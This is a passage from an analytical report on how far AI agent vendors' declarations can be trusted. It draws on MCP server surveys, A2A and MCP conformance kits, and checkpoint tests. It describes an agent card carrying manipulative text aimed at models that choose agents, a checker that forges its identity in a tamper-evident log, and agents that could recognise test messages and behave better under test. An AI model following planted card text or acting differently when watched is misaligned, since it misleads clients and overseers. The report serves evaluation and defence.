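where $p$ is the chance of detection in each period and $\delta$ is the weight the vendor gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. With $\delta = 0.9$, the loss exceeds the gain only if $p$ is above about 11%. That may be a lot to ask for rollback, because a customer can use an agent for months before needing to undo anything.

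Evidence from a real market is less encouraging than the theory. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, studied eBay auctions of baseball cards over seven months in 2001 and found that buyers paid 33–51% more when sellers claimed high quality. They then bought cards themselves, half from sellers making such claims, and had professionals grade them. The sellers with the boldest claims were more likely to send counterfeits or nothing, and their genuine cards were no better than those from sellers with modest claims. Seller ratings helped buyers avoid fraud but did not predict the quality of genuine cards. Agent software is very different from baseball cards, but an agent listed in an open registry is in a similar position to these sellers, who could describe their goods freely and change their names easily.

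When people can change names at will, a cheat can discard a bad reputation and return as a newcomer, so others have to treat newcomers with suspicion until they have earned trust. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains substantially more cooperation than this distrust of newcomers. It disadvantages honest newcomers. Entry fees could reduce that disadvantage, though they would keep some people out.

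The four sources of cost apply very differently to an anonymous agent that a client finds online and to a vendor under contract:

| Source of cost | Anonymous agent found online | Contracted vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The buyer does not know whom to sue or report | A known company answers for its advertising and its contract |
| Warranty | The buyer cannot enforce it unless someone else holds a deposit | The buyer can enforce it if the contract defines the failure it covers |
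| Reputation | The operator can abandon a bad name | Bad reports follow the company, provided customers notice the failures |
| Repeated dealing | The client may never call the agent again | The vendor can lose the renewal |

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) likewise considers self-declaration suitable for closed marketplaces but not for open networks, where malicious agents can falsify their capabilities. Even an agent that keeps the same name may escape blame. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of an agent that leaks private data. Victims may struggle to trace the leak to the agent, so its reputation would suffer late, if at all.

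A client therefore has little reason to raise its estimate when an anonymous agent declares rollback. A contracted vendor's declaration deserves more weight, but only as evidence for the weakest claim it could be making. A vendor whose product restores only the agent's saved state can truthfully advertise "rollback", so it would face none of these consequences. Following Grossman, the buyer should assume the word means only this until the vendor commits to more.

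### What a signature adds

A digital signature identifies the key that signed a text and reveals any later change to the text. The signing software computes the signature from the text and the key, without running the agent, so a signature on "supports rollback" is valid whether or not rollback works. If vendors with and without working rollback sign equally often, the signature doesn't change the 75% estimate of the buyer in the example. The signature also remains valid after the vendor replaces the model behind the agent.

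The optional signature on an agent card is most useful when the buyer already knows whom to hold responsible. A signature can make lying riskier for a contracted vendor, which can hardly deny a statement it signed. For an anonymous agent, it shows only that whoever signed last month's card also signed today's, and the operator can discard the key.

Vendors may also offer signed logs as evidence of what an agent did. Many use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later edits are detectable. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept such a log, with a field recording which checker had approved each piece of work. Their harness read that field from the checker itself, so a checker could supply a false identity and the chain would then protect the false entry against tampering.

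Records can also omit events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no reliable rule can confirm a claim such as "the agent never pays an invoice twice" from the audited party's records alone. A signed log that lists one transfer per invoice could be complete, or the agent could have made a second transfer and left it out. A rule that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so if it confirms the claim when the log is complete, it also confirms it when the claim is false. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent harness. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

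The vendor's log can still refute the claim. Zhao and colleagues assume in their model that the audited party may leave actions out of the log but does not invent them. On that assumption, a signed log with two transfers for the same invoice is enough to show the agent paid twice.

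## How often declarations match deployed systems

The 75% estimate in the last section used an invented figure for the share of vendors without working rollback that advertise it anyway. Several research teams have compared declarations with deployed software on a large scale, mostly by reading source code rather than running it. Their results depend heavily on whether they looked for undocumented functions or for documented behavior that the code doesn't implement.

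### Functions missing from the documentation

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, analysed 10,240 MCP servers from several online marketplaces. Their tool, MCPDiff, works in three steps:

1. It parses the source code and records which functions call which. Each function that no other function calls becomes a starting point, and MCPDiff follows the calls from there to build a call chain. In an invoice server, one chain might run from "pay invoice" through a balance check to the request sent to the bank.
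2. A language model summarises what each chain does. A language model also reads the server's README and manifest, the files that describe the software, and lists the features they mention.
3. MCPDiff converts both lists into vectors, strings of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and matches features by similarity.

The resulting score is roughly

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{features in the code that the documentation describes}}{\text{features in the code}}$$

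Li and colleagues sort the servers into four levels:

| Match level | Consistency | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80–100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40–80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The paper counts the partial and rare matches, 13.6% of servers, as substantial mismatches. One example is longport-mcp, a server that gives access to a brokerage's programming interface. Its documentation leaves out the functions that submit and cancel orders, so a user could connect an agent to it without realising that the agent can trade.

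The formula counts only features found in the code. Suppose an invoice server has ten features and its README describes nine, so its coverage is 90%. If the vendor adds "supports rollback" to the README without writing rollback code, coverage stays at 90%. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately because they were looking for concealed functions, and they treat a claimed but absent feature as ignorable under their threat model. The 13.6% is therefore a rate of omission, and a server can still be a full match if its README falsely says that it requests confirmation before paying.

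An incomplete declaration can also be false if it rules something out, as "read-only" does. Li and colleagues report that zerops-mcp's documentation describes its GitHub integration as read-only, while its code contains an "updateUser" function that modifies user information. The "read-only" label looks false, but they don't say whether the function acts on GitHub accounts. If it acts on other accounts, the documentation could be incomplete but literally true.

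MCPDiff also treats any uncalled function as a starting point, whether or not the server offers it to agents as a tool. In mcpx-py, a framework for building MCP servers, it found an undocumented function that can kill any process on the machine. This finding is much less alarming if the function is an internal helper that agents can't reach.

Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. The share of servers classed as rare matches falls from 3.5% among those with fewer than ten GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) to zero among the 19 with 10,000 or more. But full matches also become less common as popularity rises, and partial and rare matches together make up 13.6% of the least popular group and 25% of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 stars. Popular servers may have more functions to leave out. Substantial mismatches also vary by marketplace, affecting 11% of servers from MCP World, 14% from Smithery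 and 22% from MCP Market, though some servers appear in more than one.

### Promises missing from the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked for mismatches in both directions. They also compared the code with the tool names, inputs and descriptions that the agent's model receives, rather than with the server's README. Their program, DCIChecker, gathers a tool's main function, the helper functions it calls up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model separately whether the description is consistent with the code and whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third query to weigh the reasons given for each.

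The second, reverse question matters because the result depends on how the question is worded. On real tools, the first question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistencies. The reverse question caught all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it flagged were not real.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 17,030 tool descriptions from Python servers (11.2%) as inconsistent with their code. The most common problem was overclaiming, where the description includes something the code does not do. It accounted for 35.4% of the flagged tools, or about 675, which is 4.0% of all tools checked.

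One of them submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order directly. MCPDiff ignores this kind of false claim about a safeguard. Another tool is described as running database queries "safely", but it runs whatever it receives and saves the changes. A third is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service.

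The order tool's developer may have expected the client application to ask the user. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found a mapping server that skips its own confirmation by default on the same assumption. Of the 41 popular open-source clients and development kits they traced, 32 had no approval step before an ordinary tool call in a default setup. A description that relies on the client's prompt would therefore be false in most clients, so a claim about a safeguard has to name the component that provides it.

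DCIChecker makes mistakes of its own. Shi and colleagues had people check 200 of its "inconsistent" verdicts and 200 of its "consistent" ones, and found 8 and 5 errors respectively. The five misses look negligible, but DCIChecker judged some 15,100 tools consistent, and 2.5% of those would be about 380 more inconsistent tools. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

$$\frac{1{,}907 \times 0.96 + 15{,}123 \times 0.025}{17{,}030} \approx 13\%$$

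This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from five cases. It also means that DCIChecker probably finds about 83% of all inconsistencies, rather than the 97% it found in the checked sample, where inconsistent tools were far more common than in the full collection.

Shi and colleagues also rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistencies confirmed by hand. This comparison favours DCIChecker because DCIChecker had itself picked out 192 of them. In a more telling test with 40 artificial overclaims, the rebuilt MCPDiff caught 11 and DCIChecker caught all 40.

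Eight percent of the servers in the collection have three or more tools that don't match their descriptions, and these servers contain 60% of all such tools. This suggests that some developers repeatedly write careless descriptions. A buyer who finds one false description on a server has good reason to check the others.

### Are read-only and destructive labels accurate?

The share of tools with any annotations depends on where researchers look. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool list from every remote server in the official MCP registry in July 2026. They received 98,291 tools, and 74% had at least one annotation, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every label on each. Without that publisher, the share drops to 53%. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) sampled servers that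 users install on their own machines and found annotations on 41% of the tools from servers that started. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on only 18% of 1,856 tools.

A label may be uninformative even when it is filled in. Trofimov and Novikov found that 66% of tools had the "destructive" label set, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the label meaningless. The label was both set and applicable on only 13% of tools.

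These three counts measure how often developers declare something, not whether the declarations are true. Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring accuracy. They took the 200 most starred code repositories from the registry and 800 random ones, and used a program to flag tools that might be destructive. Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled disagreements. The models judged 269 of these tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

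Yao and colleagues then asked what would happen if every client sought approval for each tool unless its labels marked it as read-only or non-destructive. For 5.4% of combinations of a client and a destructive tool, the call would still run unapproved, because the label wrongly marked the tool as safe and the server did not require confirmation. Since every client would apply the same rule, this is in effect the share of destructive tools with both problems. A closer look at 40 repositories revealed many destructive tools that the program had not flagged, and including them raises the share to at least 10.6%.

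That answers how often a dangerous tool has a safe label. A client needs to know the reverse, how often a tool with a safe label is dangerous. Yao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Under the same rule, clients would skip the prompt for about 18% of the flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, so roughly that share carry a safe label. If 73% of flagged tools are destructive, as in the sample before weighting, then

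$$P(\text{destructive} \mid \text{safe label}) \approx \frac{0.73 \times 0.054}{0.73 \times 0.054 + 0.27 \times 0.18} \approx 0.45$$

For tools that already look dangerous, for instance because their names contain "delete" or "send", a safe label lowers the estimated probability that the tool is unsafe from 73% to 45%. A client that skipped its prompt because of the label would still be wrong almost half the time. The same label would be right far more often on an ordinary lookup tool.

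Some of these labels may not be false by MCP's own standards, which let an honest developer mark a payment tool as non-destructive, though Yao and colleagues would count it as destructive. The 5.4% combines such cases with tools that delete data but are labeled read-only, which is false by any standard. Two people also checked 60 of the models' classifications, and where they disagreed, the models had classified reversible or harmless actions as destructive. The rate of plainly false labels among the flagged tools is therefore probably below 5.4%.

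Either figure is surprisingly low if Mittal is right that vendors will claim anything when claims are free. Most developers may be honest, or a false label may currently gain them little. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, but among the 41 clients and kits that Yao and colleagues examined, only Codex CLI and VS Code skip prompts based on a label. If more clients did so, developers who wanted fewer interruptions would have a reason to mislabel their tools, and false labels could become more common.

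### Studies that run the servers

Reading code cannot show what a server does with real credentials, data and network connections. That requires running the server, and many servers don't run. Afsar drew 400 servers at random and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and 2 were unavailable. A higher share worked in a hand-picked set (16 of 24), so studies of well-known servers overstate how many servers work.

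Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, made a direct comparison between declared and observed behaviour. They began with 100 popular repositories and got 33 through their fuller test. For each, they compared whether the tools' descriptions implied contact with outside services and whether the test recorded any sign of it:

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
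| Declared | 5 | 14 |
| Not declared | 4 | 10 |

The 14 declarations in the top right may still be accurate, because the test may have lacked the password or input that would have triggered a connection. Tan and colleagues treat these capabilities as unexercised. The four undeclared cases are stronger evidence of a mismatch, because the test observed activity. In one, a desktop configuration tool tried to contact an outside host, although nothing in its description suggested network access. Even here, the program that sorted the descriptions may have missed a hint.

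For safety, Tan and colleagues skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested deleting, writing, creating or updating. This is a sensible precaution when running strangers' software, but it excludes the tools for which the declarations "destructive" and "supports rollback" matter most. Testing those tools requires a disposable copy of the environment.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports live tests of 414 MCP servers on the public internet. The tests looked for security weaknesses and led to 68 registered vulnerabilities, but a server can have a vulnerability without declaring anything false. According to Afsar, the same research found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so even an accurate survey may soon be out of date.

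### Agent cards on the public web

Researchers can read an MCP server's code when it is public, but an agent reached through A2A is opaque to its clients. A survey of the public network can therefore examine little except the agent cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from each of 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. They discarded files that lacked a required field, and their search could not cover cards that companies share only through private registries, where much business use may take place.

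Two people independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussion, the totals were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The malicious card belonged to Einstein, a cryptocurrency research agent. It contained boasts about the agent's accuracy and a statement that, for certain requests, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A human reader would probably take this statement for advertising, but a language model choosing between agents might follow it as an instruction.

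The annotators judged the text of the cards without using the agents. A plainly worded card that claims a rollback feature the agent lacks would count as benign, while a card that boasts about a working feature could count as suspicious. The split between 282 benign cards and 28 others therefore doesn't measure how many cards describe their agents accurately.

The same limit applies to SECCARD, the validator that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built to screen cards before a client uses them. It checks the required fields, applies fixed rules for signs such as hidden characters or unsupported superlatives, and asks a language model to judge the meaning. They tried nine models as judges on the 310 cards, counting suspicious and malicious cards together as untrusted. Four of the nine show the range:

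| Judge | Untrusted cards caught, of 28 | Benign cards flagged, of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 (82%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 (89%) | 14 (5.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 (96%) | 73 (26%) |
| Phi-4 | 28 (100%) | 131 (46%) |

Phi-4 missed nothing, but a client that relied on it would reject almost half of the benign agents. The gap in detection between judges widened on 260 artificial cards written to deceive, of which they caught between 26% and 92%. A client therefore learns little from a SECCARD pass unless it knows which model judged the card.

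Guirao Aguilera and colleagues inserted manipulative text into 60 real cards. GPT-5.5 detected it best, catching 97% of the altered versions and flagging one of the 60 originals. It scored 98% on "skill deception", which they define as advertising skills that mislead or differ from what the agent does. The test included no agent behaviour, so GPT-5.5 can only have detected wording that looked deceptive. If a vendor falsely added "supports rollback" to its list of skills, such a judge would have no suspicious wording to detect.

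### What share can be called false

The card survey did not compare claims about agents' behaviour with their actual behaviour, so it cannot show that any of those claims are false. MCPDiff can detect a false "read-only" claim but not a missing feature, so its 13.6% does not measure how many servers overclaim. The best available figure for overclaiming is DCIChecker's 4.0% of described tools. For safety labels, the best available figure is that 5.4% of flagged destructive tools are labelled as safe, or at least 10.6% when unflagged ones are included.

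The 4.0% figure is probably too low for a claim like rollback. Most tool descriptions promise something simple, such as searching files by name, which is hard to get wrong. Someone reading the code can also spot a missing feature more easily than a faulty one. If the invoice agent's rollback routine restores the database but then pays the supplier again, the agent's description and code may still appear to match.

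The two percentages also have different denominators. The 4.0% is a share of all tools with descriptions, including those that truthfully claim very little, while the figure for safety labels is the share of unsafe tools that claim to be safe. The buyer's calculation needed a figure of the second kind, the share of products without working rollback that declare it. None of these surveys provides that. To measure it, researchers would have to make rollback fail in a sample of products and then count how many of the failing ones advertise it.

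## Conformance tests for agent protocols

Most of the surveys above compared one text with another, such as a tool's description with its source code. For decades, telecommunications engineers have used conformance tests to check declared features in running products. Each test checks an implementation against a written requirement. The standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union describes the method in Recommendation X.290 (ITU-T, 1995), also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 9646-1.

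### The supplier's statement selects the tests

Before testing starts, the supplier fills in an implementation conformance statement, a questionnaire that lists the protocol's features, and marks which ones the product supports. Features can be mandatory, optional, or conditional, meaning mandatory only in certain circumstances. The laboratory uses the answers to decide which tests to run, so that a product doesn't fail for lacking an optional feature its supplier never claimed.

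No such questionnaire exists for agent rollback, but an invented one shows how the method works. Suppose a standard requires every agent to restore its saved state on request, and leaves restoring a database optional. The invoice agent's vendor claims both. Testing would then go as follows:

1. The vendor completes the questionnaire and a second form with practical details, such as the agent's address, the test accounts to use, and any claimed features that the laboratory has no means of testing.
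2. The laboratory compares the answers with the standard on paper. If the vendor had answered "no" to restoring saved state, the laboratory would find the problem here, before running anything.
3. The laboratory selects the tests for the mandatory features and the claimed options, and fills in values such as the name of a checkpoint.
4. It runs the tests and logs every input and output. It may start with a few basic tests to see whether the agent responds properly at all.
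5. It gives each test a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and writes a report.

A vendor that ticks "database" can advertise the feature, but the declaration also subjects the agent to tests it could fail. A client that searches agent cards for "rollback", by contrast, relies on the declaration alone.

The laboratory does not test for options that the supplier marked as unsupported, so the method can miss such options when they are in fact present. It could likewise have missed the order functions that the brokerage server's documentation left out.

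A third party, a customer or the supplier can run the laboratory. ITU-T wants comparable results in all three cases, so it asks for unambiguous test cases and a log that lets someone else check each verdict. It treats certification as a separate administrative step that may follow, outside the method.

### Capability tests and behaviour tests

A capability test checks whether a claimed feature exists. For the invoice agent, the laboratory would ask for a rollback to a checkpoint and see whether it happens.

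A behaviour test checks, as thoroughly as is practical, whether the feature follows the standard's rules in use. The tester also deliberately sends requests that are malformed or come at the wrong moment. For example, the tester might ask the agent to restore a checkpoint that doesn't exist, or request a rollback while a payment is in progress.

ITU-T considers capability tests alone an inappropriate basis for a supplier's claim of conformance. A sales demo in which the invoice agent rewinds once, with no money moved, is at best a capability test.

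Most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, even with both kinds of test, and testing can detect errors but can't prove that there are none. ITU-T also excludes performance, robustness and reliability from conformance testing, which is meant to make products from different suppliers more likely to work together. Two conforming products may still fail to do so, so ITU-T recommends testing them with each other as well.

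### The A2A compatibility kit

The A2A protocol has an official test suite, the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, which developers can run against a live agent. The kit fetches the agent card and uses the declared capabilities to decide which tests apply, much as a telecommunications laboratory uses the supplier's questionnaire. If the card declares streaming, the streaming tests become mandatory; otherwise the kit skips them. The project calls a declared feature that doesn't work "false advertising".

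The edition for version 0.3 of the protocol sorts its tests into groups. The mandatory group covers required card fields and core operations, such as sending a message or cancelling a task. Capability tests cover declared features such as streaming and push notifications. If an agent declares several transports (ways of carrying messages), it must behave equivalently over all of them. Quality tests try simultaneous requests, odd input and recovery from errors, and feature tests cover optional extras. The kit combines the results into a compliance level:

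| Level | Mandatory tests passed | Capability tests | Quality tests | Feature tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | Below 100% | Any | Any | Any |
| Mandatory | 100% | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Recommended | 100% | 85% | 75% | No minimum |
| Full-featured | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

These thresholds are lenient towards false declarations. Under the published criteria, an agent could fail every capability test and still count as "A2A Core Compliant", or fail 15% of them and still reach the level the project describes as production-ready. The kit is stricter when developers run it automatically before each release, because a failed capability test stops the release by default. Error recovery, the area closest to resuming after a crash, belongs to the quality group, where a failure can lower an agent's level but never makes it non-compliant.

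The kit for version 1.0 follows the specification's wording, according to *run-tck*, SkillsMP's guide to running it. Failing a "must" requirement blocks compatibility. Failing a "should" requirement doesn't, because the specification allows exceptions for a valid reason. The kit skips a "may" requirement if the agent doesn't declare the capability. In January, maeste (2026) submitted a to-do list for this version of the kit to the project in *Refactoring*. The list includes asking the agent for its capabilities and building a test plan from the answer, which is almost exactly ITU-T's selection step.

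An agent that declares less therefore faces fewer tests. The *a2a elixir* project, which develops an A2A library, runs the kit on every proposed change and openly lists push notifications among the features it hasn't built. This is an honest use of the kit, but two agents can report the same level after passing different tests, so a buyer needs to see which tests ran.

The kit also needs the agent to handle some test messages specially. In the 0.3 edition, when a message identifier starts with "test-resubscribe-message-id", the agent has to keep the task running for at least twice the streaming timeout, which is four seconds by default. This rule is needed because the kit can't test reconnecting to a task that has already finished. But a real invoice agent would have no reason to follow it, so the kit works best on an agent that a developer has prepared for testing. An agent that can recognise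 a test message could also handle it more carefully than a real message.

The kit does not test rollback, because a vendor would probably list it as a skill, and none of the test groups checks whether an agent can do what its skills describe.

### Do public agents comply?

UltraSkye (2026) states in the README for *a2a-compliance*, a separate test tool, that A2A's maintainers reported that "real-world endpoint compliance is near zero". The README links this claim to issue 1755 in the A2A repository but gives no number of endpoints, date or description of the tests, so the claim is hearsay. It also doesn't name the maintainer, and the issue may not have come from one, since other people can open issues on GitHub. UltraSkye has an interest in the claim because the README uses it to explain why operators need the tool.

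*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports counts of agent cards rather than working endpoints. Lane requested an agent card from 22,341 hosts in a catalogue of APIs. Of these, 20,185 answered and 65 served a card. Ten cards passed every structural check, 14 had minor omissions, and 41 broke a hard requirement.

The figure of ten is unreliable because Lane seems to have mixed two versions of the protocol. Lane tested against version 1.0 but counted the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, that field replaced the card's single address in version 1.0, and the official kit now requires it. Lane also faulted eight cards for lacking the old single address. Some of the 41 may therefore be correct version 1.0 cards, and some of the ten may be out of date.

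Two of the faults don't depend on that field. Fifteen providers served their card at a path that was dropped from the protocol in July 2025 and that current clients don't check, and 12 cards listed their skills in the wrong format. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 15 and 27 of the 65 providers have a clear fault, which is a poor record but far from near-zero compliance.

A well-formed card may not lead to an A2A agent. One of the ten that passed, from the software company Pydantic, points to an MCP server. Lane thinks providers are adopting the card as a general way to announce what they offer to agents, whether or not they intend to use A2A.

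API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a longer report on the same data, plausibly attributes faulty cards to a lack of feedback. Providers hear nothing back after uploading a card, and although the official kit is good, nothing brings it to the people who publish cards. It also reports that the ten providers with passing cards score lower on general API quality than the 41 with failing ones, and suggests that the better companies moved early and then fell behind. But if some of those companies had in fact moved to version 1.0, the checks themselves would have produced part of the pattern.

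### The MCP suite and its tiers

MCP's official conformance suite tests both clients and servers. To test a server, it connects as a client, runs scenarios such as opening a session, and records a pass or fail for each check. *Conformance Coverage* reports that mcpkit, a software development kit (SDK) for building MCP software, passed all 30 server scenarios, which contained 42 checks.

The maintainers use the suite to grade the official SDKs. The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a Tier 1 SDK to pass 100% of the tests and a Tier 2 SDK to pass 80%, with no minimum for Tier 3. It also sets maintenance standards, such as fixing critical bugs within seven days for Tier 1 and two weeks for Tier 2.

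These percentages cover only "applicable required tests", which excludes tests marked as pending or skipped, tests of experimental features, and disputed tests. No tier requires protocol extensions such as Tasks, which handles long-running requests and so is closer than most of MCP to pausing and resuming. The 80% threshold also gives every test the same weight, so a run the size of mcpkit's could fail any six of its 30 scenarios and still meet the threshold.

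An SDK's maintainers assess it themselves and submit their evidence to a working group of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, which makes the final decision. For the official Ruby SDK, the MCP documentation describes an audit in which Claude Code checks the pass rate and documentation and drafts the submission report. In ISO/IEC's terms, this process is close to first-party assessment with an internal review, though outsiders can check the result because the test suite is public. The group may demote a Tier 1 SDK once a test has failed continuously for four weeks, so the Tier 1 label doesn't guarantee that every test passes today.

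Developers can also give the suite a list of failures they expect. According to Plain's *expected failures*, a file from a web framework with its own MCP server, a listed failure still produces an exit code of 0, which automated build systems treat as success. One entry can exempt every check in a scenario. The list helps developers notice new faults before they have fixed a known one, but a passing build badge doesn't imply full conformance, so a buyer needs to see the individual results.

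### A check or a reason for every requirement

A 100% pass rate means little if the suite doesn't test large parts of the specification. The Model Context Protocol maintainers adopted a rule called SEP-2484 in 2026 to prevent an SDK from being "100% compliant" while lacking major features. They also noted that a reference implementation, a working example of a new feature, shows only that someone can build it. Another developer may read the same specification differently.

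Before a change to the protocol's observable behaviour becomes final, someone has to add a test scenario to the suite, and the reference implementation has to pass it. The scenario comes with a traceability file that has a row for every "must", "must not", "should" and "should not" in the proposal. Each row lists the check that tests the requirement or explains why the requirement isn't tested. Failing a "should" check produces only a warning, and "may" requirements need no row.

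The maintainers accept two kinds of reason for excluding a requirement from the tests. The first is that the requirement is observable but the suite can't test it yet, in which case the file should link to an open issue about the gap. The second is that the requirement concerns something that never appears in the protocol's messages, such as how a client displays information. The sponsor, who guides the proposal through review, confirms that the file is complete. If a proposal has ten "must" requirements and eight exclusions, the maintainers want the sponsor to find out whether the proposal is hard to test or the test's author stopped early.

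This is better than a bare percentage because a reader can see what the suite leaves out and why. But the rule applies only to new proposals, so any that were already final when it took effect need no file or tests.

### Why "read-only" can go untested

SEP-2484 exempts some changes entirely, including "schema annotations that do not change validation or runtime behavior" and security recommendations about hardening an implementation. The rule doesn't mention tool annotations by name. A "read-only" label arguably affects runtime behaviour, since a few clients skip a confirmation prompt for tools labelled this way.

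Even on that reading, the suite would be unlikely to test whether the label is true. The four existing hints are older than the rule, so nobody has to write tests for them. Tests for a new hint, such as "reversible", would be limited by the rule's definition of observable behaviour, which covers messages, effects on the connection such as HTTP status codes, and the output of a local process. If the invoice agent's "read-only" lookup tool starts marking invoices as viewed, its messages can stay exactly the same. The suite can check that the label is a valid yes-or-no value, but detecting that the label is false would require checking the database.

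The rule that clients distrust annotations from untrusted servers is also hard to test. It governs a decision inside the client, so a sponsor could reasonably exclude it as unobservable. Advice to enforce "read-only" through database permissions would also need no test, under the exemption for hardening.

A server could therefore pass every applicable test even if all its tools were falsely labeled, and a client could pass every test even if it treated those labels as true. Building the server with a Tier 1 SDK wouldn't prevent this, because the server's author writes the labels.

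### What a pass shows

Passing a conformance test suite is good evidence that a product sends correct messages on the paths the suite tested. This matters to a company that wants its invoice agent to work with other companies' software, and a pass is much better evidence than the vendor's word.

Passing a conformance test is not evidence that an agent's actions are safe or reversible. For example, the A2A kit's mandatory tests include cancelling a task, but a correct cancellation does not reverse any payment the agent has already made.

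Maintainers of these suites could fairly reply that they never set out to test whether an agent can undo an action. A protocol suite has to serve both weather agents and invoice agents, and it cannot specify what undoing an action would mean for each. ITU-T likewise limits conformance to external behaviour. Its test report template includes a warning that conformance testing gives little assurance that products will work together, although that is the purpose of the testing.

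That defence is weaker for the 0.3 edition of the A2A kit, because the project draws much broader conclusions from the results. It describes the top level as suitable for "full production deployment with confidence", and its sample release script prints "deployment approved" once the mandatory tests pass. UltraSkye's tool borrows the same four levels, and its README shows an example agent reaching "full featured" with 16 passes and the security checks turned off. A manager deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices could easily read such a label as an assessment of how the agent handles payments.

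A single pass is also less informative when an agent uses a language model. ITU-T wants a test to give the same verdict every time, but the model may choose different actions on different runs. If the invoice agent paid twice after 5% of crashes, a test that ran once would miss the fault 95% of the time. The tester would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing a duplicate payment, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Message formats vary much less, so they are better suited to a suite that runs each test once.

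ITU-T describes conformance resolution tests for faults that a standard suite can't reach. The laboratory may use tools specific to the product to force an internal event, such as a reset, and then examine one requirement in depth. One such test would be to crash the invoice agent in mid-payment and check for duplicate payments. ITU-T does not standardise these tests and considers them unsuitable for judging overall conformance. They are meant to give a definite yes or no on a single point, which is what a buyer worried about duplicate payments needs.

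## Controlled tests of checkpoint and resume

In July 2026, Khan ran tests of this kind on five agent frameworks: CrewAI, LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, pydantic-graph and Microsoft's AutoGen. Most of the tests stopped a small program partway, resumed it, and counted how many times each step had acted on the outside world. *Resume Means Resume*, which Khan posted in August, compares the counts with a written set of properties and with the frameworks' own documentation.

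### Six properties of a resume

None of the five frameworks publishes rules for resuming that a program could check, so Khan wrote some. There are six properties, shown here on the invoice agent:

1. Prefix continuation: the run carries on from the state that its completed steps left behind. If the agent had looked up the invoice and obtained approval, it still has both after a restart.
2. Effect exactly-once: each completed step has its external effect once. The bank receives one transfer, however often the process stops.
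3. Fork determinism: a fork is a new branch that starts from an old checkpoint. If the manager approved the payment and someone later opens a fork with the answer "reject", the new branch follows the rejection.
4. Checkpoint validity: the framework never saves data that breaks the format the developer declared, such as an empty value where an amount should be.
5. Consume-once: one approval releases one payment, and a stray second copy of the approval does nothing.
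6. Recovery determinism: two recoveries from identical saved records make the same choice about which steps to skip and which to repeat.

A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six, so Khan also requires that a run eventually finishes.

The exactly-once rule applies within a single branch. A fork is a request to do part of the work again, so a second payment on a fork is correct under these rules. A company that never wants to pay an invoice twice also needs the bank to reject repeated references.

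Khan wrote the properties in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can check every reachable state. A reference design satisfied all six properties in models with 59 states and 7.4 million states, and a machine-checked proof extends the result to models of any size. Khan then added faults to the model one at a time. Restarting from the first step broke three properties, and ignoring a changed answer broke only fork determinism.

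Each property can fail while the others hold, except that exactly-once already forbids the second payment that a stray approval might cause. A vendor's "yes" to "can it resume?" therefore establishes very little. The modelling provides no evidence about real frameworks, so Khan relies on the tests for that.

### When a retry looks like a second answer

Suppose the manager approves, the agent acts, and then another "approve" arrives for the same approval step. If the network delivered the first message twice, the agent should do nothing. If someone deliberately opened a second branch with the same answer, perhaps to have the model draft the email again, the branch should run. If the message contains only the answer and the checkpoint's address, the framework receives identical input in both cases.

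Khan proves that no framework can then handle both cases correctly. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the framework opens a new branch with probability $q$, it mishandles a retry with probability at least $q$ and a deliberate second answer with probability at least $1-q$, and

$$\max(q,\ 1-q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

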